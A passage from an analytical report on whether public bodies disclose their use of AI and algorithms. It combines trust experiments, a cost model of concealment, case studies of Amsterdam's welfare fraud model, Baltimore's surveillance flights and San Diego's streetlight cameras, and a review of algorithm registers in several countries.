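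These older experiments concerned things that were bad in themselves, such as a chemical spill. Using AI need not be bad, and if an operator says nothing about it, people may hear no bad news. An operator therefore has more reason to stay silent about AI than about a spill that outsiders are likely to notice.

### When does hiding pay?

Suppose announcing a system costs an operator an amount of trust D, exposure costs it E, and the chance of exposure is p. Announcing costs D for certain. Hiding costs E if the system is exposed and nothing if it isn't, so on average it costs p × E. Hiding therefore pays if p × E is less than D, or in other words if

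p < D/E.

For example, if announcing AI use loses half as much trust as being found out, an operator that cares only about trust will hide the system unless it thinks the chance of exposure is at least 50%.

Schilke and Reimann's experiments provide figures for D. The table combines two of these with invented figures for E to show how low the chance of exposure must be for hiding AI use to lose less trust, on average, than announcing it.

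| | Exposure costs 20% of trust | Exposure costs 24% | Exposure costs 32% | Exposure costs 48% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor (announcing costs 16%) | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| Designer (announcing costs 20%) | 100% | 83% | 63% | 42% |

Even if the professor would lose three times as much trust by being exposed as by announcing, hiding loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below a third. So a finding that exposure is worse than disclosure doesn't by itself show that honesty is the better policy for the operator.

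The Rhine experiment gives a different sort of estimate, because Fennis and Stroebe didn't measure trust in a company that had spilled nothing. If people would have rated the company with a poor reputation 3.0 without the spill, announcing cost it 0.17 points and exposure cost it 0.69, so the threshold is about 25%. If they would have rated it 3.5, the threshold is about 56%. For the company with a good reputation, the two losses were practically equal, which puts the threshold near 100%. Such a company would gain almost nothing by coming forward. (Fennis and Stroebe suspect that the spill did no damage to its reputation at all, in which case it had no reason to hide the spill either.)

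Fennis and Stroebe describe an earlier study in which a politician who revealed his own scandal had almost as much support as when participants heard of no scandal. If disclosure reduces support that little, hiding a scandal is the better strategy only when exposure is very unlikely.

#### Whose chance of exposure?

The chance of exposure rises with the period an operator considers. If outsiders have a 10% chance each year of discovering a hidden system, the chance that they have found it is 27% after three years, 65% after ten and 69% after eleven. With a threshold of 67%, an agency that expects to use the system for more than ten years has reason to announce it. An official who expects to leave in three years has reason to keep quiet, because a successor will probably face the consequences. Something like this happened in Australia, where the public service commission could not penalise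 officials who had already left.

If a fine or other sanction adds an amount F to the loss from exposure, announcing becomes the better choice once F exceeds D/p − E. With the professor's D of 16 and an E of 24, a 10% chance of exposure means F must exceed 136, more than five times the loss of trust from exposure. If the chance is 30%, F must exceed only about 29. Tripling the chance of detection therefore cuts the necessary penalty by more than three quarters, which is a strong argument for inspections over heavy fines that operators rarely face.

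According to Glessmer, Schilke and Reimann recommend making disclosure either voluntary or compulsory, but say a compulsory rule needs enforcement that people know about. Without enforcement, the rule would mostly punish honest operators, who would lose trust by complying while others hid their AI use and risked being found out. Schilke and Reimann suggest enforcing the rule with AI detectors, which Glessmer calls questionable. For government systems, an inspector could instead check contracts, budgets and software inventories, at least where the agency keeps them.

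Schilke and Reimann also recommend making AI use normal and legitimate in the workplace, which would lower D. If D fell from 16 to 8 and E stayed at 24, the threshold would drop from 67% to 33%. But if people objected less to AI in general, E might fall too, and halving both would leave the threshold unchanged. Hiding AI use would become less attractive only if people grew more tolerant of AI but still objected to concealment.

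A fault in the system can raise or lower the threshold. Suppose the operator would lose another 30 points of trust if the fault came out, and that exposure always reveals it. If an announcement leads outsiders to the fault half the time, the operator loses an average of 16 + 15 = 31 points by announcing and 54 if exposed, so the threshold falls from 67% to 57%. If an announcement always leads them to the fault, the operator loses 46 points by announcing and the threshold rises to 85%. A fault therefore gives the operator more reason to hide the system only if announcements attract serious scrutiny, so a rule requiring announcement depends more on enforcement as scrutiny improves.

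This calculation assumes that operators weigh the trust they might lose. ITG had good reason to, since its clients could trade elsewhere. A benefits agency has no competitors, so it may worry more about delays, lawsuits and awkward hearings. Other operators never decide to hide anything. Rotterdam had no complete list of its algorithms, and an inspector asking for one would probably have helped more than a fine.

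### Public bodies

*The Disclosure Dilemma*, by Long, Oyewole and colleagues, came close to staging the exposure of a government body's AI use. In December 2024, the researchers showed 1,500 American adults four health messages from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. One group saw a label saying that AI had generated the messages, a second saw a label saying that AI had edited them, and a third saw a statement that no AI was involved. A fourth group saw nothing about AI until they had read all four messages, when they were told that AI had generated them. The messages were real CDC posts that, as far as the researchers knew, people had written, so the quality was the same for every group.

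People who found out late about the CDC's AI use trusted the agency less, and considered it less transparent, than people who knew from the start. It isn't clear how much the early label reduced trust. According to the paper's abstract, early disclosure preserved the agency's credibility, but according to its introduction, disclosure reduced the agency's trustworthiness and perceived expertise. When the messages didn't mention AI, people didn't suspect it, which supports the assumption that hiding AI use doesn't reduce trust until someone finds out.

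In Fennis and Stroebe's stories, the news came out at the same point whoever revealed it. In the CDC experiment, the news came late, but no journalist or auditor uncovered it. Real exposures usually combine a delay with an outside source, so they may reduce trust more than either experiment suggests. Participants in the CDC experiment waited only minutes, and they read a post about sore throats, which involved no decision about them.

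#### Announcing the benefits, leaving out the risks

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, studied decisions with higher stakes. They asked 1,201 people in the UK to read about tax administration, welfare claims and bail. Some descriptions had people doing the work, while others had AI doing routine parts of it and explained the benefits. A third set added a paragraph saying either that the government could no longer manage without the AI, that people couldn't effectively challenge its decisions, or that nobody could easily see how it reached them.

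Average trust in government rose from 3.21 when human officials did the work to 3.71 when the description gave only AI's benefits, yet people felt they had less control over government decisions. When the description included any of the three problems, trust fell below the level for human officials. The feeling of losing control averaged 4.14 on a seven-point scale for human officials and about 5.4 when the description of AI included a problem. Between 66% and 71% of people who read about a problem wanted the state to use less AI.

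The rise in trust is easy to overstate. Unlike the descriptions of human work, the descriptions of AI included promised improvements, so people may have liked the improvements regardless of what produced them. One of the two questions about trust also asked whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", and a description of greater efficiency would raise that score.

Still, the result suggests that D can be negative for a public body. If announcing a system in glowing terms wins trust, the agency has a reason to announce it and leave out the problems. The Australian government did roughly this with Robodebt when it announced the scheme publicly but kept quiet about the legal advice against it.

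Studies of news and other labelled content disagree about whether more detailed AI disclosure helps. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared news articles that had no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one, and found that only the detailed version reduced trust. But Long and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Altay and Gilardi in which readers assumed that an AI label meant complete automation, and the penalty for the label disappeared when they learned that AI had only helped. Perhaps detail helps when the truth is milder than people imagined and hurts when it is worse. If so, operators with the most troubling systems have the most to gain from a short, vague notice.

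#### Trust depends on who is asking for it

In *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 4,198 Americans in late 2021 and early 2022 about police plans to use AI. The descriptions of these plans varied in whether the local sheriff or the FBI would use the tool, and whether it would predict crime or look for misconduct by officers. Half the descriptions also said the agency lacked the resources and expertise to use the tool fully.

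People trusted sheriffs to use AI responsibly more than they trusted the FBI, by 0.27 points on a five-point scale. Average support was still slightly on the side of opposition for both agencies, at 2.84 for sheriffs and 2.76 for the FBI. The preference for sheriffs was strongest among Republicans, while strong Democrats trusted sheriffs slightly less than the FBI. The same announcement could therefore reduce trust in one agency more than in another, and more among some residents than others.

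Neither the tool's purpose nor, more surprisingly, the agency's admission that it lacked expertise made an overall difference. Police had told the public about the tool in every version, so the survey can't show what would have happened if a newspaper had revealed it. Together with Fennis and Stroebe's results, though, the survey suggests that the agencies people already trust would lose the least if they were found out.

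#### Does telling people stop it working?

Operators sometimes argue that disclosure would make a system less effective as well as less popular. Psychologists have tested a related claim about nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options. A common nudge is a default, such as enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt out. Critics have argued that defaults work only while people don't notice them.

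Studies of nudges mostly find that disclosure doesn't make them less effective. *Nudging* (Schütze, Spitzer and Wichardt, 2025) found that telling people about a default did not weaken its average effect. *Transparency effects on policy compliance* (Paunov, Wänke and Vogel) found that explaining how a default works can strengthen its effect. *‘Fear of the Light’?*, a review by Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, also concluded that transparency doesn't make nudges less effective. *Impact of Transparency on Nudge Effects*, apparently another version of that review, adds that the existing studies have serious limitations.

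The comparison with pension defaults is more relevant to systems that make recommendations or send reminders than to those that look for fraud. Someone who learns about a pension default usually has no reason to fight it, but someone committing benefit fraud has a reason to avoid detection.

In the CDC experiment, people who were told from the start that AI had written the health messages retained 17% less of the information. If the same thing happened in an actual campaign, some people would learn less about the signs of skin cancer because the messages were accurately labelled. A public body could reasonably count that against labelling each message, but it could still tell the public that it uses AI to write some of them.

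### Distrust can spread to other systems

An agency that hides a system also risks damaging trust in other agencies. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies, with 3,724 participants, on how people react to learning that a government algorithm or employee has made a mistake. Participants were more likely to expect another algorithm to repeat an algorithm's mistake than to expect another employee to repeat an employee's.

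The researchers attribute this to people seeing algorithms as similar to one another. In a separate survey, 300 people rated on a seven-point scale how much they saw various algorithms and human officials as members of their own group. The officials averaged 5.34 and the algorithms 1.86. People tend to see more variety within their own group than within other groups, so they may infer more about other algorithms from one algorithm's failure than about other officials from one official's failure.

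This generalisation is often mistaken, because agencies buy or build their systems separately. An error in an Arkansas program for disability care is weak evidence about a tax office's software. But the generalisation is sometimes reasonable. Michigan and Australia, for example, both accused people of fraud or overpayment after spreading their earnings evenly over time. Someone who had read about Michigan would have had good reason to ask how Australia's software handled irregular work.

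Hiding AI use is more attractive to an agency than it should be when exposure would also lower trust in other agencies. Suppose again that announcing lowers trust in an agency by 16 points and exposure lowers it by 24, but that exposure also lowers trust in other agencies by a combined 24 points. The agency considers only its own loss, so it hides the system if the chance of exposure is below 67%. If it considered everyone's losses, it would hide the system only if the chance were below 33%. A central government that answers for all its agencies therefore has more reason to require announcements than any single agency has to make them voluntarily.

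Longoni and colleagues studied failures, however, and learning only that AI was involved may not have the same effect. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, with or without a statement that ChatGPT had produced it. The statement lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and made people less interested in the policy. It had no clear effect on support for the policy or on general worry about online misinformation.

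This result is more persuasive than most because Wang and colleagues drew their sample at random from British addresses, whereas many labelling experiments rely on people who sign up for online surveys. The penalty they found looks modest, at about 4% of the scale's range, but it is a drop in belief in an article and can't be compared directly with the percentages for professors and designers. If ordinary announcements do little damage to trust beyond the system itself and failures do a lot, other agencies have an interest in learning about a risky system before it fails in public.

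### Is losing trust a bad thing?

Lost trust harms the operator, but it can be useful to the public. Experts judged Rotterdam's fraud model little better than random selection. A resident who trusted the city less after hearing about the model would have been right, and a councillor who trusted the city less might have asked for the model's results. If an operator announces a bad system and loses no trust, it probably left something important out of the announcement.

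Ideally, an announcement would lower trust in bad systems but not in good ones. The experiments give little sign that people make this distinction. In the police survey, people ignored a plain statement that the agency lacked the expertise to use its tool fully. In the British study of tax, welfare and bail, three different problems reduced trust by similar amounts. Both surveys asked people to react to a few sentences about an imaginary plan. But councillors, auditors and journalists can ask further questions, and oversight depends more on them than on the average reader.

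Distrust also doesn't always lead to complaints. Longoni and colleagues warn that people who hear about a failed government algorithm may become less willing to apply for public services at all. Someone who never applies for a benefit receives no decision to appeal and isn't counted in the agency's error rate. If exposure drives people away, it can make the agency's record look better while the people who most need help go without it.

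Nearly all these experiments also measured trust within minutes. People who dislike what they have just read may forget it by the following week, as some of the Facebook users seem to have done, or they may get used to a system because it already exists. But trust may fall further as hearings and court cases reveal more. The second Robodebt settlement came almost six years after the government admitted that the debt at the centre of the court case was unlawful.

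A more useful experiment would describe both sound and faulty systems, have the operator announce some and a journalist expose the others, and follow up with participants months later. It would also let them act, for example by requesting their own file, signing a complaint or voting on whether to keep the system. Fennis and Stroebe's free CD-ROM was a small step in this direction because it recorded a choice as well as an opinion. Requests for files would be better evidence about oversight than another trust score, because a person can distrust an agency for years without asking it a question.

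## Does announcing a system before use lead to better oversight?

To see whether announcements change what councils, auditors and courts do, we need real systems that operators announced before using them, ideally alongside similar ones they hid. The closest cases are in Amsterdam, Baltimore and San Diego.

### Amsterdam tested a fraud model in the open

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over from caseworkers in choosing which welfare applications to send to investigators. The city hoped the model would send fewer people, and that a larger share of the cases it sent would contain mistakes. The model calculated a risk score from 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. Officials trained it on 3,400 past investigations and chose a type of model whose workings are fairly easy to follow.

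According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), Amsterdam's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, first heard about the model in autumn 2021 and told the city to stop in March 2022. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, a platform for research about the city, the committee also objected to using age as a risk factor and to the lack of democratic control.

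Officials removed age and some other variables but continued the project. This fits the argument of *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026), which studied 22 documents about three American public-sector systems. It found that agencies record the kinds of public input that fit their procedures and filter out demands not to use a system at all.

In spring 2023 the city added Smart Check to the national register. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists the kinds of data the model used, the points at which employees would check its results, and the assessments the city had carried out. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, reporters who requested the code and documents in January of that year got them immediately, whereas other agencies had resisted for months or years. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so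 the reporters wrote tests that officials ran on the real data.

Officials told the city council about the pilot only in March 2023, the month they had planned to start it. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, felt that they were informing the council, not asking it to decide.

#### The bias changed direction

The city considered the model fair if it wrongly flagged the same share of applicants in every group. The first version failed this test. It flagged 53 of every 100 applicants without Dutch nationality, about 18 of them wrongly, and 35 of every 100 Dutch applicants, about 14 of them wrongly.

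Another common definition of fairness, which compares the share of each group's flags that were wrong, gives the opposite answer. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, 40% of flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33% for non-Dutch applicants. If one group makes more mistakes than another, making a model fairer by one of these definitions tends to make it less fair by the other. The city chose the first definition because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

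To correct the model, officials changed how much weight it gave to past cases. Cases in which people with a non-Western nationality had made mistakes now counted for less, and similar cases involving people with a Western nationality counted for more. In tests, this almost closed the gap by nationality. The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications during a few months of 2023, and the bias came back the other way round:

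| | Nationality with more wrongful flags | Gender with more wrongful flags |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Lighthouse Reports also found that the corrected model mostly led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding mistakes. Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favorable account, in which the model appeared to beat the old method and only the bias results were inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports published the figures behind its account, which makes it easier to check. The model's threshold was probably too low, which would explain some of the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the threshold would have been easy,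 but the bias was harder to explain.

#### What openness cost, and what it prevented

The project's manager wanted about another year to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later told the council that he would have struggled to justify a pilot whose algorithm showed "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him.

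The city's own tests found the fault, and the city could have run the same tests on a secret pilot. Openness probably had more effect on how the city responded. Sweden's social insurance agency kept its hidden model for seven years after official inspectors found unequal treatment, while Amsterdam dropped Smart Check within months. Groot Wassink's explanation suggests that he acted partly because other politicians could see the results. But the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had brought down a government two years earlier, so he had more reason than most officials to be careful.

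The city estimates that it spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on Deloitte. Much of this presumably went on building and testing the model, which the city would have had to pay for even if it had kept the project secret. By being open, the city may also have lost the chance to fix a model that it had expected to save €2.4 million a year.

The harm avoided is harder to estimate. If the city had kept using Smart Check at the pilot's pace for four years and three months, the time Rotterdam's model stayed hidden, it would have scored roughly 16,000 to 27,000 applications. The range is wide because accounts of the pilot's length vary from three to five months. However, the city went back to caseworkers, who have biases of their own, so only the additional wrongful investigations under Smart Check would count as avoided harm. The city promised a report on the caseworkers' biases but had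 postponed it several times by June 2025. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes it as fairer and more accurate than staff.

### Baltimore flew the same planes twice

Baltimore's police used surveillance planes from Persistent Surveillance Systems secretly in 2016 and publicly in 2020. The planes photographed a large part of the city about once a second so that analysts could follow people and cars to and from crime scenes.

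*Baltimore's Eye in the Sky* (Morris, 2016) reports that the planes made roughly 100 flights and took more than a million photographs between January and August 2016. Residents learned about them that August, when Bloomberg Businessweek revealed the programme. Police published the flight figures in October and said the flights would continue despite strong public resistance, but the planes did not return until 2020.

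In April 2020 the city's spending board approved a six-month trial. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, paid for it on the condition that outsiders evaluate it, according to the Policing Project, a New York University group that audited the programme. From May to October, planes flew for up to 11 hours a day. According to the Pulitzer Center, critics worried about civil liberties and the targeting of communities of color, while supporters were alarmed by the number of murders.

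The announced trial produced much better evidence than the 2016 flights, which had left the public with little more than a count of hours and photographs. RAND's *Preliminary Report Suggests Baltimore Aerial Investigation Research Pilot* (2021) found small increases in the rate at which police solved serious crimes, but drew no conclusion about whether the planes were effective. A survey of 844 residents found signs of support, according to the University of Baltimore's *Schaefer Center Report Finds Signs of Local Support*, but its response rate was only 5.2%, so respondents may not have been typical.

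The announcement also let opponents sue before the first flight. The ACLU of Maryland did so in April 2020, but a judge refused to stop the programme, and a three-judge appeals panel upheld his decision in November. Later that month the Policing Project (2020) filed a brief with the appeals court, drawing on its inside knowledge of the programme. In June 2021 the full court ruled 8–7 that using the planes' data without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. Police had grounded the planes eight months earlier but still held some of the images, so the court rejected the city's argument that the case no longer mattered.

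Opponents therefore got a ruling that limits similar programmes in Maryland and four other states, but they didn't prevent any flights. The 2016 programme led to no comparable ruling. The comparison is still imperfect, because opponents had learned from the earlier scandal what to look for, and the funder had a reason to insist on outside evaluation. Some of the scrutiny in 2020 may have been a delayed result of the exposure in 2016.

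### San Diego announced streetlights and got police cameras

In 2016 San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and sensors, according to PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a newspaper history reposted by a campaign group. The city promoted them as a way to save energy and study traffic. KPBS (2024) reports that police began requesting the footage for investigations in 2018 without the public's knowledge. After residents found out and objected, the mayor ordered the cameras off in September 2020 until the city had rules for them.

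A police captain said that the cameras kept recording even after they lost their data connection, and that officers could ask other departments to take one down and download its footage, according to Times of San Diego's *City Council Passes First Reading of Amended Surveillance Ordinance* (2022).

The city's 2022 surveillance law required a new Privacy Advisory Board to review every surveillance tool and the council to approve it. The council then loosened the requirements. It had given departments a year to get their existing tools approved, but in 2023, when no tool had completed the process, it extended the deadline to 2026, Cities Today reports. In January 2024 it exempted city staff on federal task forces, security cameras at public facilities and a police database from the board's review, according to Courthouse News.

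The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board reviewed a new proposal for the streetlight cameras under the new law. In June 2023 it unanimously advised the council to reject them, partly because police had not provided enough information about the vendor or protected the system well enough against unauthorised access. But that August the council approved cameras and licence plate readers on 500 streetlights. The board's *Smart Streetlights Update* (2024) reports that in July 2024 police used the law's emergency clause to install them at 14 locations before the city's Pride events. The board had too few members to meet that month. KPBS's *San Diego's surveillance watchdog hobbled as mayor leaves vacancies unfilled* (2024) reports that a former member accused the mayor's administration of delaying appointments to stifle oversight.

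On 16 November 2026 the council voted 7–0 to end its contract with Flock, the company behind the plate readers, and to shut off both the readers and the streetlight cameras. Several members had changed their minds around the time it emerged that an officer may have used the cameras to track a domestic violence victim, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). Three years earlier, the board had warned that protections against misuse were weak. Because of the law, the council heard about the problem before the cameras returned, but most members seem to have needed a specific allegation of misuse to act on it.

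### How local surveillance approval laws work

San Diego's law belongs to a family of American laws that usually go by the name Community Control Over Police Surveillance, or CCOPS. By 2021, 25 places had passed one, according to a study that Pandey and Saxena cite. The ACLU's *CCOPS Model Bill* (2024) holds that councils should seek meaningful public input before they decide whether to fund, acquire or use a surveillance tool. The details vary, but a typical law has four steps:

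1. The police or another department writes an impact report on the tool and a policy for using it.
2. The city publishes these documents and discusses them at a public meeting, sometimes after an advisory board has reviewed them.
3. The council votes. In Oakland, it may approve a tool only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs and that civil liberties are safe.
4. If the council approves the tool, the department reports every year on how it has used it.

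Some laws also close a gap that let New Orleans police avoid a council vote by using free tools. *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing* (Fidler, 2020) found that ten of the 14 laws it examined cover technology that police get from the federal government. Only three ban secrecy agreements with vendors, and two more require cities to publish them.

#### Do councils ever refuse?

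Fidler found active oversight in seven of the 14 places and none in four smaller ones, which may have had nothing to review. Two laws were too new to judge, and she couldn't tell whether Nashville was applying its law. Santa Clara County, Oakland and Davis had gone furthest. They approved tools, collected annual reports and required police to revise their policies.

Outright refusals seem to be rarer. The ACLU of Northern California's undated statement *Oakland Becomes Latest Municipality to Reclaim Local Control Over Surveillance Technologies* named three Californian cities that turned down contracts for license plate readers, but it listed them separately from the places with approval laws. A council can evidently refuse a tool without a special law, as long as someone asks it to approve the purchase.

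City councils rarely vote anything down, so a low number of refusals doesn't prove that they approve surveillance tools without thinking. In California, about 1% of city council votes fail and 87% are unanimous, according to *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026). Supporters may also revise or withdraw a weak proposal before a vote, as happened with live facial recognition in New Orleans. The number of revisions is therefore a better measure of a law's influence than the number of refusals, although it misses tools that police never propose because they expect objections.

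#### Do police comply?

Police don't always follow these laws. In 2021 a lawsuit alleged that Oakland's police and city attorney had withheld documents that the city's privacy commission had requested. Pandey and Saxena report that the commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff to pursue the missing information. In Detroit, they write, police signed a facial recognition contract in 2017 without the council's approval. The city passed an approval law in 2021, but it has an exception for emergencies and lets police define them.

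New York City's surveillance law lets the council demand reports on a tool but not reject it, and the city's police have complied only minimally, according to Hogan Lovells' *Surveillance report*, which summarizes a 2021 study of such laws in at least 15 places. The study found that transparency had improved significantly where the laws had worked, but that it was too early to judge many of them. In *The Master's Tools and a Mission*, Southerland (2023), who wants to abolish police surveillance technologies, sees significant shortcomings in the laws but still considers them worth using.

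### Are the cities that announce just more careful?

Cities that announce their systems may also be more careful in other ways, which would make announcement look more effective than it is. Amsterdam handed over its code when it was confident that the model was fair. A city with worse test results would have had less reason to share its code. Similarly, research described in Lawfare found that approval laws tended to stall in cities where strong mayors objected or police had close ties to lawmakers. The cities that passed them may therefore already have been more willing to challenge their police.

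Comparing a city with itself avoids some of this difficulty. Baltimore had the same police department and the same planes in both years, and San Diego put cameras on its streetlights both before and after its law. But both cities moved to open approval after a scandal, so their residents and officials were already on alert. A city that announced its first system without a prior scandal might attract much less attention.

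An announced system can also go through a long review without anyone seriously asking whether it should exist. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania spent four years preparing a tool that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment, and commissioned an ethical review before launching it in August 2016. The county stressed that it had consulted the community at six meetings. Pandey and Saxena found that the outside participants named in the county's records were professionals such as service providers, advocates and a family court judge. The records did not show that any of the families the tool would score took part.

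Outside researchers could at least study the tool. One analysis that Pandey and Saxena cite found that if the county had followed the algorithm alone, the rates at which it opened investigations for Black and white children would have differed by 20%. Staff who used their own judgement alongside the score cut that gap to 9%. A county that hid its tool could have made the same comparison privately, but nobody outside could have used it to argue against giving the score more power.

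## Do public registers make AI use visible enough to oversee?

Outsiders could study the models in Amsterdam and Allegheny County because both authorities had told people about them. A public register should make this routine by listing every system an authority uses before anyone has to ask. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first city registers in September 2020, and by 2024 researchers had mapped 69 similar lists worldwide, as Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026) report in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*

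Under the Dutch national standard, an entry has sections on general information, responsible use, how the system works, and the entry itself. Nine European cities developed a more detailed standard, with separate fields for the data that trained the system and the data it uses on live cases, an optional field about bias, and a field on how people can object. Officials fill in all of these in their own words.

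For an entry to help someone challenge a decision, three things have to happen:

1. She, or a journalist or lawyer acting for her, finds the entry.
2. She recognises the decision that affected her.
3. She learns whom to question or how to contest the decision, while there is still time.

A Rotterdam resident can now find the register entry for the city's old fraud model, but the entry doesn't show whether a score led to her own interview. She is still better off than someone whose city never listed its model, listed it after their deadline to appeal, or described it only as a way to work more efficiently.

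### Systems that nobody lists

Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025, listing 409 systems. Only 42 of the government's more than 200 departments and agencies appear in it, according to *Bureaucratic Silences*. Some of the others may not use AI, so this doesn't show how much is missing. The absence of a well-known system is better evidence that the register is incomplete.

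Canada's immigration department has used a tool called Chinook since 2018 to summarize visa files so that officers can decide faster. Immigration lawyers complained that refusals had become generic. Chinook isn't in the register under that name, although it might appear under another. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department maintains Chinook is a tool based on Microsoft Excel and not AI. If the department is right, the register can be complete without giving applicants any information about Chinook.

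Europe has a similar problem with definitions. In 2025 the European Commission issued non-binding guidelines on what counts as AI under the EU's AI Act. Peljto and colleagues note that the guidelines give logistic regression as an example of a method that doesn't count. The French family benefits fund used logistic regression for its risk score, one of Europe's most disputed scoring systems, so it could argue that the score doesn't belong in any register that copies the Act's definition.

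Voluntary registers also let operators leave out their most sensitive systems. Germany has no national register, but the federal government runs a platform called MaKI, which it describes as a central transparency register for the federal administration. In May 2026, MaKI listed 115 systems in use. Peljto and colleagues found none from the Federal Criminal Police or the Federal Police, despite credible reports that German law enforcement uses AI.

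The Netherlands opened its national register in December 2022, nearly two years after the childcare benefits scandal brought down its government. A 2024 study by Nieuwenhuizen, which Peljto and colleagues cite, found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. Amsterdam's first register, like Helsinki's, left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing, though Amsterdam later listed Smart Check.

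A register can remain sparse after it becomes compulsory. Britain launched its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021 and made it compulsory for central government departments in 2024. In January 2025 the standard's website still held only 33 records, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025). The requirement doesn't cover local police forces or councils.

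American federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year, but these inventories can be incomplete. The best measure of how much they can miss comes from a lawsuit in which three advocacy groups sought internal records from the Department of Homeland Security. *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026) reports that in May 2024 the department's immigration enforcement agency, ICE, was operating about 42 AI tools, but the public inventory listed only 23.

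Differences in counting can explain part of a gap like this. The same records list about 75 systems for Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another part of DHS, but only 62 were active, and CBP's public page now lists roughly 60. ICE's gap is harder to explain this way, because Mackler describes all 42 tools as operating. She also points out that DHS decides for itself which systems are too sensitive to publish.

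AI inventories can omit systems, and they can also list systems that aren't AI. In 2024, GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, found that the Department of Homeland Security did not check whether the entries in its inventory were AI. One of the two cybersecurity systems listed was not AI.

### Entries that come late or disappear

Federal agencies reported more than 3,000 AI uses for 2025, according to a Nextgov story that Froude (2026) cites in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) reported 238 of them. Law enforcement was its most common use of AI, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

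Mobile Fortify is an app that lets officers compare a person's face or fingerprints with government records. ICE and CBP began using it in May 2025. DHS updated its AI inventory that summer without including the app, and first listed it in January 2026, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). DHS had a legal duty to announce the app, but the news site 404 Media revealed it first.

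A wrong entry can have the same effect as a late one. In January 2026 DHS listed an ICE translation tool as not yet in use, but the corrected inventory it published that July gave a start date of June 2025. Officers had therefore used the tool in immigration interviews for about a year before the public could find out, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, nevertheless praised the corrected entry, which named the vendor, the risks and the steps taken to reduce them.

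A yearly list delays disclosure even when every agency obeys the rules. If an agency launches software the day after publishing its inventory, the software won't be listed until the next edition a year later. By then, most people with only three months to appeal will have missed the deadline. Requiring agencies to list software before they first use it would prevent this.

One objection to listing planned systems is that they would make the systems that matter hard to find. Lorenz's detailed 2025 proposal for a German register would leave out systems still in development, partly because only a quarter of the systems on MaKI were in use at the time. Canada's register also mixes planned and active systems, with 44% in development and 39% in production. But readers can filter a register by status if officials keep each system's status correct. Leaving out planned systems would also prevent people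 from objecting while a system is still easy to change.

People may also need old entries to contest past decisions. In July 2026 DHS retired its entry for Hurricane Score, which ICE had used since 2019 to rate, from one to five, how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases continued. Mackler reports that the score depended partly on how closely ICE was already monitoring someone, so strict monitoring could raise a person's score and justify stricter monitoring. A retired entry still gives a lawyer the tool's name and start date. But DHS deleted, without giving a reason, its entry for an assistant that airport security staff had used since 2024 to sort queries from the public.

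An agency may still be using a tool that it lists as "retired". *Five Findings from an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security* (Shah, 2025) identifies entries in an earlier inventory that DHS had marked as retired after merely deciding that the tools weren't AI. Shah directs one of the groups that sued for the ICE records.

### Entries that leave out what people need

*Bureaucratic Silences* is based on a reading of all 409 entries in Canada's register. One researcher labelled recurring themes and sorted them under three headings: the software itself, the office procedures around it, and the room it leaves for human judgement. Three colleagues then reviewed the labels, and the four settled disagreements by discussion. They also noted omissions, such as an entry for a working system that never mentions errors. They did not calculate how often two people labelling separately would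 have agreed, so their simple counts are more reliable than their judgements about tone.

About 86% of the systems are for government employees, and many entries list shorter queues or less routine work as expected benefits. Few explain how staff learn to use the software or what they should do when it is wrong. Almost a quarter don't specify what data the system uses.

A register entry with little detail may do no harm for a chatbot that helps officials search their own documents. It matters much more for Fuzzy Search, which the border agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods. Fuzzy Search draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register, but its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags. A traveller who read the entry couldn't tell whether an officer may ignore a flag or has to act on it.

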